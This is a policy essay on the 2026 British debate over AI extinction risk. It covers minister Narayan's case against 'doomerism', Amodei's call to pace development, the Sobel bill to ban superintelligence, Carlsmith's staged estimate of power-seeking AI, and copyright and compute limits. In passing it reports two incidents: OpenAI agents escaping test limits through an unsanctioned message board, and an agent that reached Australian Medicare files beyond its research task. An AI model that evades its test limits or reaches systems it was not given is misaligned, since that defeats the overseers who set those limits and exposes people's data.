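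Gold is right that no science of forecasting supports the number. But his objection applies equally to Narayan's "pretty low", which has no track record behind it either, and not knowing the odds is a poor reason to assume they are small. Hubinger's other statement, that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, is harder to dismiss. It is a claim about the present, and few people are better placed to make it. He also had little to gain by saying this about his own employer.

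That same week Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for "extreme caution". In July more than 1,300 AI workers had signed a letter asking the US government to create safeguards that would deliberately slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI. Officially, Anthropic was less alarmed than Hubinger. Its August safety report rated as low the risk that a highly capable model would conduct AI research on its own with catastrophic results, though the company was less confident of this than before and reported "early signs of potential acceleration". The report assessed present models, while Hubinger was giving a private guess about the next ten years, so the difference between them doesn't mean that either was dishonest.

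### Amodei's case for slowing down

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. His first reason for wanting to slow down was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wrote that this recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He said it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". His second reason was the Hugging Face incident.

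In his most specific forecast, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expected the possible damage to grow from there if companies made AI more powerful without adequate guardrails. He gave no probability for the botnet and relied on his judgement of how fast the models are improving, but people will be able to check the forecast by September 2027.

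He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
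3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

He said that "pacing does not mean halting." Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he had thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. He believed researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

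This is hard to call doomerism, though some people did. Prasannarajan (2026), in *Alarmist Intelligence*, used the word for the mixture of Amodei's plea for restraint and predictions of extinction within a decade. Amodei had earlier put the word in quotation marks in an essay, as one of the accusations his company faced for talking about risk. He also wrote in that essay that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that Anthropic had always sought "a middle way" between refusing to build the technology and building it recklessly. Narayan also wanted a middle ground, but after the summer Amodei's version included slowing the whole industry, so the phrase alone does little to identify a policy.

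Amodei also has an interest in coordinated pacing, which he argued would let developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. That would benefit a company near the front. In 2024 the Lords committee had worried about this kind of rule-making by incumbents. But Amodei was also asking for limits on his own company and inviting inspectors in. His motives are not evidence of whether models are improving as fast as he thinks.

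His promise of access for evaluators came at an awkward moment for the British government. Earlier in September, according to a CBS News report cited by Maxwell, Anthropic had said that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security organisations outside the United States, including the AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had recently tested OpenAI's most powerful model before its release. Two months earlier, Narayan had told MPs that companies gave the institute access because it was good at its work, and that this made a law unnecessary. The institute was presumably just as good at its work in September, so its ability does not seem to have been enough to secure access to Anthropic's model.

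In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depended on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The same caution applies to Hubinger's forecast of 10 per cent, which depends partly on what governments will do, so a government can't treat it as fixed.

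### Gates and the billion deaths

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September that AI was "certainly powerful enough" to drive events that caused a billion deaths. He added that it was "pretty hard to get to 100%", and that there had never been a weapon as powerful as people with ill intent using the latest AI tools (Reyes, 2026, *AI could be used to kill 1 billion people, Bill Gates warns*, New York Post). His example was bioterrorism, and he wished it were easier to tell a person who wants to design a drug from one who wants to design a weapon.

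Reyes called this humanity's "near extinction", but a billion people are about an eighth of the world's population. Gates was describing an enormous crime that most of humanity would survive, and he doubted the outcome that Hubinger thought more than 10 per cent likely. He was also talking about people misusing AI, whereas Hubinger and Coxon feared systems that nobody could control. In 2023, Clifford had also distinguished between many people dying and everyone dying, and headline writers had missed the distinction.

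Gates gave no probability or date, although his wording suggests that he thought the tools were already powerful enough. So the September warnings do not show that experts share a single prediction. Coxon said that extinction was possible by 2030, Hubinger gave it more than one chance in ten by 2036, Amodei feared very costly cyberattacks within a year, and Gates feared mass murder with AI's help. Someone who heard all four in one month might well have thought they were saying the same thing.

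### What the Sobel bill would forbid

The parliamentary campaign for a ban began before these warnings. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, had argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal and that the AI Security Institute would be a suitable regulator. He introduced his bill on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, had drafted the bill and published it the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

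ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Most definitions instead compare a system's intellect with a human being's. Under the bill's test, a machine that surpassed every mathematician alive would be legal if it posed no such threat, while a much narrower system that could reliably defeat the country's cyber defences might be illegal.

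This is reasonable, because a court can't easily measure intelligence and people fear superintelligence for its power over them. But prosecutors would struggle to show that a system had such power before the system used it. The drafters therefore added controls on what they call precursors, which would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence.

The draft lists four precursor skills that a minister must regulate if a system can perform them without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data. Work designed to materially improve one of them would count as helping to develop superintelligence, which would itself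 be a crime.

Another precursor is automated AI research, or recursive self-improvement, which Amodei said companies should pursue very carefully, if at all. The draft bill goes further. It would make it an offence in Britain for developers to set out to let AI systems carry out substantial research without a human specifying or approving the goals and methods before each important stage.

An individual who developed a superintelligence, either deliberately or by recklessly disregarding the risk, could be imprisoned for life, as could one who deliberately automated AI research in the forbidden way. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would order the model destroyed. It would be no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or that the company had followed a voluntary code.

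The Home Secretary would be responsible for enforcement and could delegate it to another public body. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who was using it and for what. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity. In an emergency, the order could be made even if the company had broken no law, for up to six months at a time. Staff who reported offences would be protected.

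The draft is still rough. For example, the clause that sets fines for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection. The wording before Parliament may differ. The breadth of the offences is a more serious problem. Security companies improve AI's ability to find weaknesses in software so that they can fix those weaknesses, and on a plain reading some of that work would be criminal, since good intentions are no defence. Narayan told the Labour conference that Britain must "harden and build" its defences, and it would be unfortunate if a law against superintelligence hindered that work.

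The bill would not criminalise work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, and most of the companies Coxon and Amodei were talking about work mainly in the United States. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be most affected. The drafters knew this, and their bill would oblige the government to seek a worldwide prohibition with inspections, hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject, and rehearse its plans for the arrival of a superintelligence built elsewhere.

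By mid-September the bill had barely started its passage through Parliament. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was not due until 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. MLex says MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue.

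### The letter to Burnham

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the SNP and other parties. They included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party; Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister; Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland; and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Fifteen were former ministers.

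The 70 signatories are a wide range of people, and few of them have any other cause in common. They make up about 5 per cent of the two Houses, as the Commons has 650 members and the Lords has between 700 and 850, depending on the date.

The worry was certainly more widespread than that. Ministers could not sign a letter asking for something the government opposed, and many MPs avoid open letters as a rule. A person can also fear superintelligence and still think this ban a bad idea. Darren Jones, who had been chief secretary to the Treasury under Starmer, responded to Coxon and Hubinger by calling for a multinational treaty on superintelligent AI. In December 2025, Sobel had claimed the support of more than 100 parliamentarians for an earlier ControlAI statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also has signatures from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so dividing its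 total by the membership of Westminster would overstate its support there.

Viscount Camrose was a surprising signatory of that statement, because as Sunak's AI minister he had assured people that AI was not all "doom and gloom". Dodds and Russell, who had pressed Narayan in the December debate, also signed. None of them needs to believe that catastrophe is likely. A person who thought the chance was one in fifty could reasonably support a ban, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. So even 5 per cent may be too high an estimate of the share of parliamentarians who were doomers in the strict sense. If Narayan was complaining about numbers in Parliament, the letter is weak support for him. He may have been thinking of how much attention doomers were getting, or of the campaigners and journalists around them.

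The signatories' best argument starts from what the companies' own people had admitted. Hubinger said there was no plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon said that researchers who saw the danger kept going because they expected their rivals to. A rule that binds all competitors is the usual remedy when each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone, and only governments can make one. Sobel argued that the sacrifice would be modest, because a ban on the most powerful systems would leave specialised, tool-like AI free to develop. The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, which sets out his case, adds that Britain has spent years presenting itself as a leader in AI safety. Banning superintelligence at home would also make Britain look more sincere when it asked other countries to do the same.

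It is doubtful that action by Britain would lead to action worldwide. President Trump had called talk of AI risk a hoax, and the White House had reportedly warned G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global rules, according to Ahmed. A coalition of the willing could go ahead without the United States, and it might agree on inspections or on what to do in an emergency. But it could not stop the race that Coxon described, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States.

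### "Not the right approach"

The government replied that it did not support the bill, which it called "not the right approach", but it did not dispute that superintelligence might be dangerous. Later that month, Narayan said at a Politico event at the Labour conference that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and that Britain had, in effect, already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind there.

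John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the minister was "overstating the position under English law", as Breese reports. A developer may train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime. The obstacle Narayan had described was the expense of buying the rights to enormous quantities of text, which a rich enough company could pay. The bill's life sentences would be a much stronger deterrent.

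Copyright law is also poorly suited to preventing extinction, because it protects authors and artists and doesn't regulate how dangerous a model is. A company could train its system abroad and then run it on British computers. The Sobel bill would forbid this if the system met the bill's definition of superintelligence. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to the picture agency Getty Images' case against the AI company Stability AI, the closest British courts had come to testing the question. Getty had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

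Narayan's point about electricity and data centres was better. If nobody can build a superintelligence in Britain, a British ban prevents very little, and he could fairly ask what the bill would achieve before other countries joined in. But he is trying to end the shortage of both. His duties include the AI Growth Zones, and each data centre that opens in one makes it less safe to rely on the shortage instead of a law.

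## The minister's case for a middle ground

While Coxon, Amodei and Gates were in the news, Narayan set out the government's position in stages. He published an article on AI regulation in The Times in mid-September, wrote to Liam Byrne on 23 September and spoke at the Labour conference a few days later. PoliticsHome reported his complaint about doomerism on 1 October, and he gave a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He generally held that AI's dangers were real but mostly well short of extinction, and that Britain would gain more from building defences than from passing a ban.

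Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September, apparently after hearing that Narayan had sent his cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation. In a short reply, Narayan said he had sent no such letter, and enclosed the Times article as a statement of the government's approach. He added that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This did not commit them to anything, but it left open the possibility of a new law, as Narayan had also done in July.

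Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had already written to Narayan about the Hugging Face incident on 4 September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She asked what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient. At the conference later that month, Narayan told Fortune that testing, the main thing those commitments provide, was "good but clearly insufficient".

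### Cyberattacks first

When Fortune's Kamal Ahmed asked Narayan about Coxon's warning of extinction, Narayan said he was "much more focused" on cybersecurity, where he saw a lasting rise in the risk to organisations and individuals. He then mentioned the spread of tools that could help people make biological and chemical weapons, and then "instances where models go beyond what humans have asked them to do". Cybersecurity was the only danger he explicitly ranked, and he may have listed the other two in the order he thought of them. But he introduced the last with "yes, I am concerned", which sounds like a concession to the questioner.

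British security officials give him good support for putting cyberattacks first. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. For example, a criminal can set an AI agent on a hospital's network without caring what it breaks, while the hospital has to be sure that its own agent won't switch off something a patient needs. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed.

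There is less evidence of actual attacks. According to Martin, software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. When AI models got into real systems during tests over the summer, most used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. This supports the minister's case for better defences, because an organisation can fix exposed passwords cheaply whatever it believes about superintelligence.

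But it also means that the danger he considers most pressing is still largely a forecast. He was rightly willing to act on it before the wave of attacks had arrived, so he can't dismiss the risk of extinction merely because nothing like it has happened yet.

The ranking also depends on whether he was thinking of how likely each danger is or how much harm it would do. Britain has about 69 million people, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction means 69,000 expected deaths in Britain alone, more than almost any cyberattack would cause. To rank extinction below cyberattacks by expected deaths, he would have to think it much less likely than one in a thousand, or think that the government could do little about it. He could also distrust such calculations when the probability is a guess, as many people do. He has never given a figure, but his remarks in July about the impossibility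 of "total containment" suggest that his ranking rests partly on the belief that the government could do little.

### Can testing be insufficient and doomerism excessive?

A few days before he complained of doomerism, Narayan changed his tone on testing. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, took Narayan's conference remarks to mean that testing was "no longer enough". In December 2025 Narayan had told MPs that the AI Security Institute was "uniquely the best in the world" at its work (Parallel Parliament). In July he had challenged anyone who wanted to replace the voluntary system to show that the alternative would do better.

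The two statements are compatible. A test before release can reveal what a model can do, and the developer can then strengthen its safeguards. But the test doesn't protect a water company from attack by a model that another developer released without safeguards. Someone who expects many such attacks will want the water company to improve its defences, even if they don't believe that AI will kill everyone. This seems to be what Narayan meant, since he told countries to "harden" their defences just before calling testing insufficient.

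These views are harder to reconcile when it comes to disobedient models. The usual argument for extinction starts from systems that do things nobody asked them to do. If such behaviour is becoming more dangerous and tests can't be relied on to prevent it, the early part of the argument is stronger than it was in July, when Narayan called the whole scenario "pretty low-probability". Hubinger or Coxon could also have said that the risks had grown and that testing was clearly insufficient. Narayan differs from them on the rest of the argument, which explains how a misbehaving system would lead to the end of humanity.

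### The "logical loops"

Narayan replied to Coxon and Hubinger that the "logical loops" on the way to extinction were severe. The best-known attempt to work through them is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in ways their makers did not intend and permanently disempower humanity.

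Carlsmith was concerned with systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power could help them. He divided the route to catastrophe into six conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were met.

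| Condition | Probability, given the earlier conditions | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
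| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives none of these steps a probability below 40 per cent, and the total falls to about 5 per cent because there are several uncertain steps. So his work gives Narayan some support on the number of loops but less on their severity. The total is also sensitive to the inputs. It ranged from about 0.1 per cent to about 40 per cent when Carlsmith used the lowest and highest figures he found plausible for each condition.

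In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Events since then have mostly concerned the first two conditions. Companies are now building agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and they compete hard to sell them. Treating those two conditions as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives a total of about 10 per cent. The similarity to Hubinger's estimate is partly a coincidence, because Hubinger's was for extinction by 2036 and Carlsmith's was for permanent disempowerment by 2070, which some people might survive.

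The summer's incidents are also weak evidence about the fourth condition, because they did minimal damage. Amodei feared a hijacking of the internet, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, not far below Carlsmith's threshold. Events so far provide little evidence about the fifth condition, where Narayan's doubts probably matter most. People might still be able to shut down a swarm of agents that had done enormous damage.

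Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about extinction for many years, objects to this way of estimating, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving any step a probability close to 100 per cent, so the more steps an author lists, the lower the final estimate will be. Someone who thinks the outcome is as likely as not would have to give each of six equally likely steps a probability of about 89 per cent, and few people would write down a figure that high six times. When estimating a step, people also forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened, and they leave out other routes to the same result.

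One of Yudkowsky's examples is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver on Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages at which the campaign might fail, gave Trump roughly an even chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. But the method was flawed, because a candidate who had survived the first four stages would be very strong and would have a far better than even chance at the fifth.

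The same flaw could affect Carlsmith's fifth condition. If AI systems have already seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, then evidently they are capable and people have failed to control them at least once. The 40 per cent estimate may or may not allow enough for this, which is a matter of judgement. But the damage might alarm governments into acting in time, which would make the later steps less likely.

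Splitting an argument into steps can also correct the opposite error, because a detailed story often seems more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Those asked about a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a suspension alone, although two events together can't be more probable than either one. Stories about AI takeover are usually detailed, so it is sensible for a minister to ask for each step separately.

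Some sceptics, however, include steps that the argument does not need. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* describes the doomers' scenario as a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence, after which systems may escape control, reprogram themselves with new goals and wipe out humanity. Many people do tell the story that way, but Carlsmith's version needs neither a sharp transition nor systems that rewrite their own goals, because the danger comes from goals the systems acquired in training. Narayan did not say which loops he had in mind, so it is unclear whether he was rejecting Carlsmith's version or one closer to the film plots Persuasion's writer mentions.

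Narayan's policy would make sense to someone who accepted Carlsmith's reasoning, because better defences would make it harder for AI systems to turn early damage into permanent power. If they cut the fifth probability from 40 to 20 per cent, the total would halve to about 2.6 per cent. The disagreement between Narayan and the people he calls doomers is therefore partly about how much defences can achieve against a system more capable than the people defending. Defences that are very useful against the agents of 2026 might be nearly useless against a superintelligence.

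### Copyright and computing power as a ban

Narayan's claim that copyright was already part of a ban on superintelligence referred to one kind of model. He said it was "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture", according to Breese. Nearly all of today's large language models use this architecture.

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copying a substantial part of a protected work usually requires the owner's permission, and storing the work on a computer counts as copying. Developers ordinarily copy texts and pictures to train a model. A company that did this in Britain with unlicensed material would therefore usually infringe copyright, whether the model was a transformer or any other design.

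Since 2014 the Act has contained an exception for computer analysis of works that a person already has lawful access to, but only for non-commercial research. A British university could therefore train a language model under this exception, and a company could train one on material it owned or had licensed, as Buyers pointed out, so Narayan was wrong to call all such work illegal.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* did not settle how the Act applies to training, because Getty had dropped that part of its claim. The High Court still had to decide whether Stability AI could lawfully bring its finished image generator, Stable Diffusion, into Britain. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures, which a company may not import or distribute. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but held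 that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store or reproduce the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over early versions of the model that generated Getty's watermark. The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright question.

This is a problem for the minister's claim. Under the High Court's reasoning, a company could train a model abroad on unlicensed work and then offer it in Britain, provided the model did not contain copies of that work. The law might discourage a company from training a dangerous system in Britain, but it would do little to keep the same system out. The law could also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2024 the government consulted on an exception that would have let companies train on copyright works unless the owners objected. This economic reform would have removed half of Narayan's ban.

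The other half is the shortage of data centres and electricity, which is real. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 advanced AI chips from Nvidia. A year earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 roughly comparable chips, about 18 times as many, and it soon doubled that number. Isambard-AI also serves many research groups, while xAI could devote much of Colossus to a single model.

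The government has been trying to close part of this gap. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, the then technology secretary promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and a 20-fold expansion of the public computing available to British researchers. Even twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, roughly as many as xAI had on one site in 2024. Public computing alone is therefore unlikely to produce a superintelligence.

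Kendall said the government had launched four AI Growth Zones for private data centres, in Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East and two parts of Wales, and expected them to bring in £100 billion of investment. When the government invited bids for the zones, it wanted sites that could eventually draw at least 500 megawatts, compared with the roughly 150 that the first Colossus needed. If the zones develop as ministers hope, a shortage of power will no longer be a reason that frontier models can't be trained in Britain.

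The location of the computers also matters less than Narayan implied. Researchers in London can design a model and direct its training on machines in another country, which is one reason it can be hard to prove that training took place in Britain. Neither copyright nor a lack of electricity would stop them, but the Sobel bill would, at least in theory, because it covers people who develop superintelligence in Britain wherever the hardware is.

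### Factory inspectors and foreign models

The Imperial speech was Narayan's most careful attempt to explain what he wanted in place of a ban. He began with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills. The laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that to protect people, a government has to build institutions "with deep expertise to act" as well as pass laws. His modern example was the AI Security Institute, which he said had more than a hundred technical experts.

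The factory inspectors of 1833 are a good example of why a law needs expert inspectors, but the example also points towards legislation. An Act of Parliament created their posts, and they could enter a factory without the owner's consent and make rules with the force of law. In October 2026 the institute had no such power and tested models by agreement with the companies.

On foreign models, Narayan argued that no country could be "an isolated island", because developers were releasing increasingly capable models openly. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download and run it, and neither the developer nor a government can recall every copy. He therefore wanted an international agreement through the G20 as well as action at home. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but said he would not "look to law alone".

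This is hard to dispute as far as it goes. A British law can't prevent a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from training a model. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that even an international effort by Britain to prevent loss of control needs the United States and China to take part. Once a model is freely available, improving defences may be almost the only useful thing a country can do alone.

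But few of Narayan's critics thought that law alone would be enough. Sobel's supporters wanted an international agreement as well as a bill. What a British law could add depends on the kind of model. Parliament can do little about a model that anyone can download, but it has more influence over a company that sells access to models on its own computers, has British customers and employs people in London. It could require such a company to let the institute test a model, or to report promptly when its AI agents break into someone's network.

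The government moved in this direction soon after the speech. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause would give them very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their platforms. This is close to the legal power Maynard asked about in July, and it suggests that Narayan's colleagues, at least, no longer considered voluntary access enough.

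However, companies can respond by withholding their products. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC in December that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models and was not something that any one country could pass (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Narayan had been nervous about the same thing in July. The worry is reasonable because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States, and its security services would like to examine new models early. But it also applies to the government's own clause. If the threat of withdrawal rules out a law on testing, it is hard to see how ministers could ever use the powers they were seeking.

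Surprisingly, Narayan also said in the October speech that people were crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". In March he had written, in an answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces, that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress". The October phrase went further and made the arrival of superintelligence sound more or less certain. It may have been only a speechwriter's flourish, but if he meant it, he had accepted the first step of the doomers' argument less than two weeks after complaining about them.

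### What the speech promised and how people received it

Most of Narayan's promises concerned cybersecurity. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* (Woollacott, 2026) lists plans to build on two pilots in which officials had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. The government would also consider stronger legal protections and ways to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that a National Cyber Action Plan was coming and that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, was leading a programme across departments.

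The work on near misses may be the most useful of these. Aviation authorities learn a lot from incidents in which nobody was hurt, and people could also learn from cases where AI agents escape their limits without doing much damage. Narayan's main example was an OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government system. It was researching health statistics in June when it reached files on a site for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026). The Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records, but its Prime Minister complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to reveal the breach, according to an ITPro report that Woollacott links to. A duty to report would address that complaint, but Narayan promised only to look at how incidents could be identified.

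Narayan was firmer with the developers, though he announced no penalty for those who ignored him. He told them to heed warnings from their own scientists and to investigate unexpected behaviour. He also said, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Taken literally, that rule would stop a company from releasing a superintelligence until somebody found a way to align it, and Hubinger had said that Anthropic had no plan for doing so. The rule would still allow the company to build one, and an agent can escape before release, as OpenAI's had.

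Journalists focused instead on Narayan's remark that a breach of Britain's cyber defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable". *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* (Ingham, 2026) dropped the "likely" and turned a breach into a major attack. The Australian breach he had used as a comparison had apparently done little harm. Journalists had edited Clifford's remarks in the same way in 2023. Narayan may have minded less, since a frightening headline about hackers could persuade companies to spend money on security. In November he called a serious breach "extremely likely" and said that public bodies and companies were not ready for one, according to *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'* (Stan, 2026).

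A minister who objects to doomerism can consistently say all this, provided his objection is to talk of extinction. If he also thinks alarming language does harm by putting people off a useful technology, then what he said added to the problem. Many listeners won't distinguish between an AI that empties their bank account and one that kills them, since both are reasons to distrust AI.

Reactions to the substance of the speech were mixed. ITPro asked in the subheading to Woollacott's report whether the new pledges went far enough. Ingham reported the speech alongside a call from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, for more testing of models. Bailey and Narayan did not necessarily disagree, because testing can be worth expanding even if it is insufficient on its own. But Narayan had shifted emphasis from testing to defence, while Bailey wanted more of the testing that Narayan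 had just described as inadequate.

Later in October he criticised the other side. He said technology tycoons must not be allowed to "let rip" with AI, but insisted that Britain had a part to play in developing it (Hughes and Lloyd (2026), *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*). These remarks are probably the clearest indication of what he meant by boomerism. They also made his middle ground clearer. He supported rapid adoption, with a state strong enough to restrain the companies. Almost any minister since 2023, including Sunak, could have agreed with that, and the difficult choices are about which restraints to write into law.

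### Present harms

Some people who dislike talk of extinction have little sympathy with Narayan's reasons. They complain that such talk draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, and they want stricter rules for products now in use, while Narayan wants more people to use those products. The two camps might both welcome a speech against doomerism but disagree about nearly every policy that followed.

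In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim about attention. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, some of whom read about AI as a threat to humanity. This made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion just after the reading, so they can't show how ministers divide their time or which bills get a place in the parliamentary timetable.

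A single policy can often serve both purposes. A duty to report incidents could cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself as well as an agent that broke out of a laboratory. Inspectors with the right to examine models could look for dangerous biological knowledge and for the failures that let Grok produce sexualised images. Making companies responsible for what their agents do would help victims of ordinary fraud today and give developers a reason to control more powerful systems later. Narayan recommended a "yes, and" approach to catastrophic and lesser risks in 2024, and in the Imperial speech he discussed intimate images and children's use of social media before national security.

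However, banning superintelligence would not help a person whom an algorithm had unfairly refused a loan, and measures against one danger can make another worse. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. If a company gives only a few approved customers access to its most capable model, outside researchers will find it harder to discover that the model is biased or gives bad medical advice. Narayan's instruction not to release uncontrollable systems would have the same drawback, though it would be well worth accepting if a system really were uncontrollable.

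Institutions can also work on only so many subjects at once. When ministers narrowed the AI Security Institute's remit in February 2025, they dropped bias, among other subjects. People who worry about discrimination therefore have a real grievance, but talk of extinction probably didn't cause the change. Ministers had largely stopped mentioning extinction by then, and they justified the change on national security grounds, which Narayan also now puts first.

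## Evidence put to Parliament and the Prime Minister

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech at Imperial College, MPs questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. The hearing began a long inquiry by Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) Committee. On 29 November the AI Security Institute, which Narayan oversees, warned Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Both the MPs and the institute's directors were worried about loss of control, which Narayan had ranked below cyberattacks.

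### The hearing of 13 October

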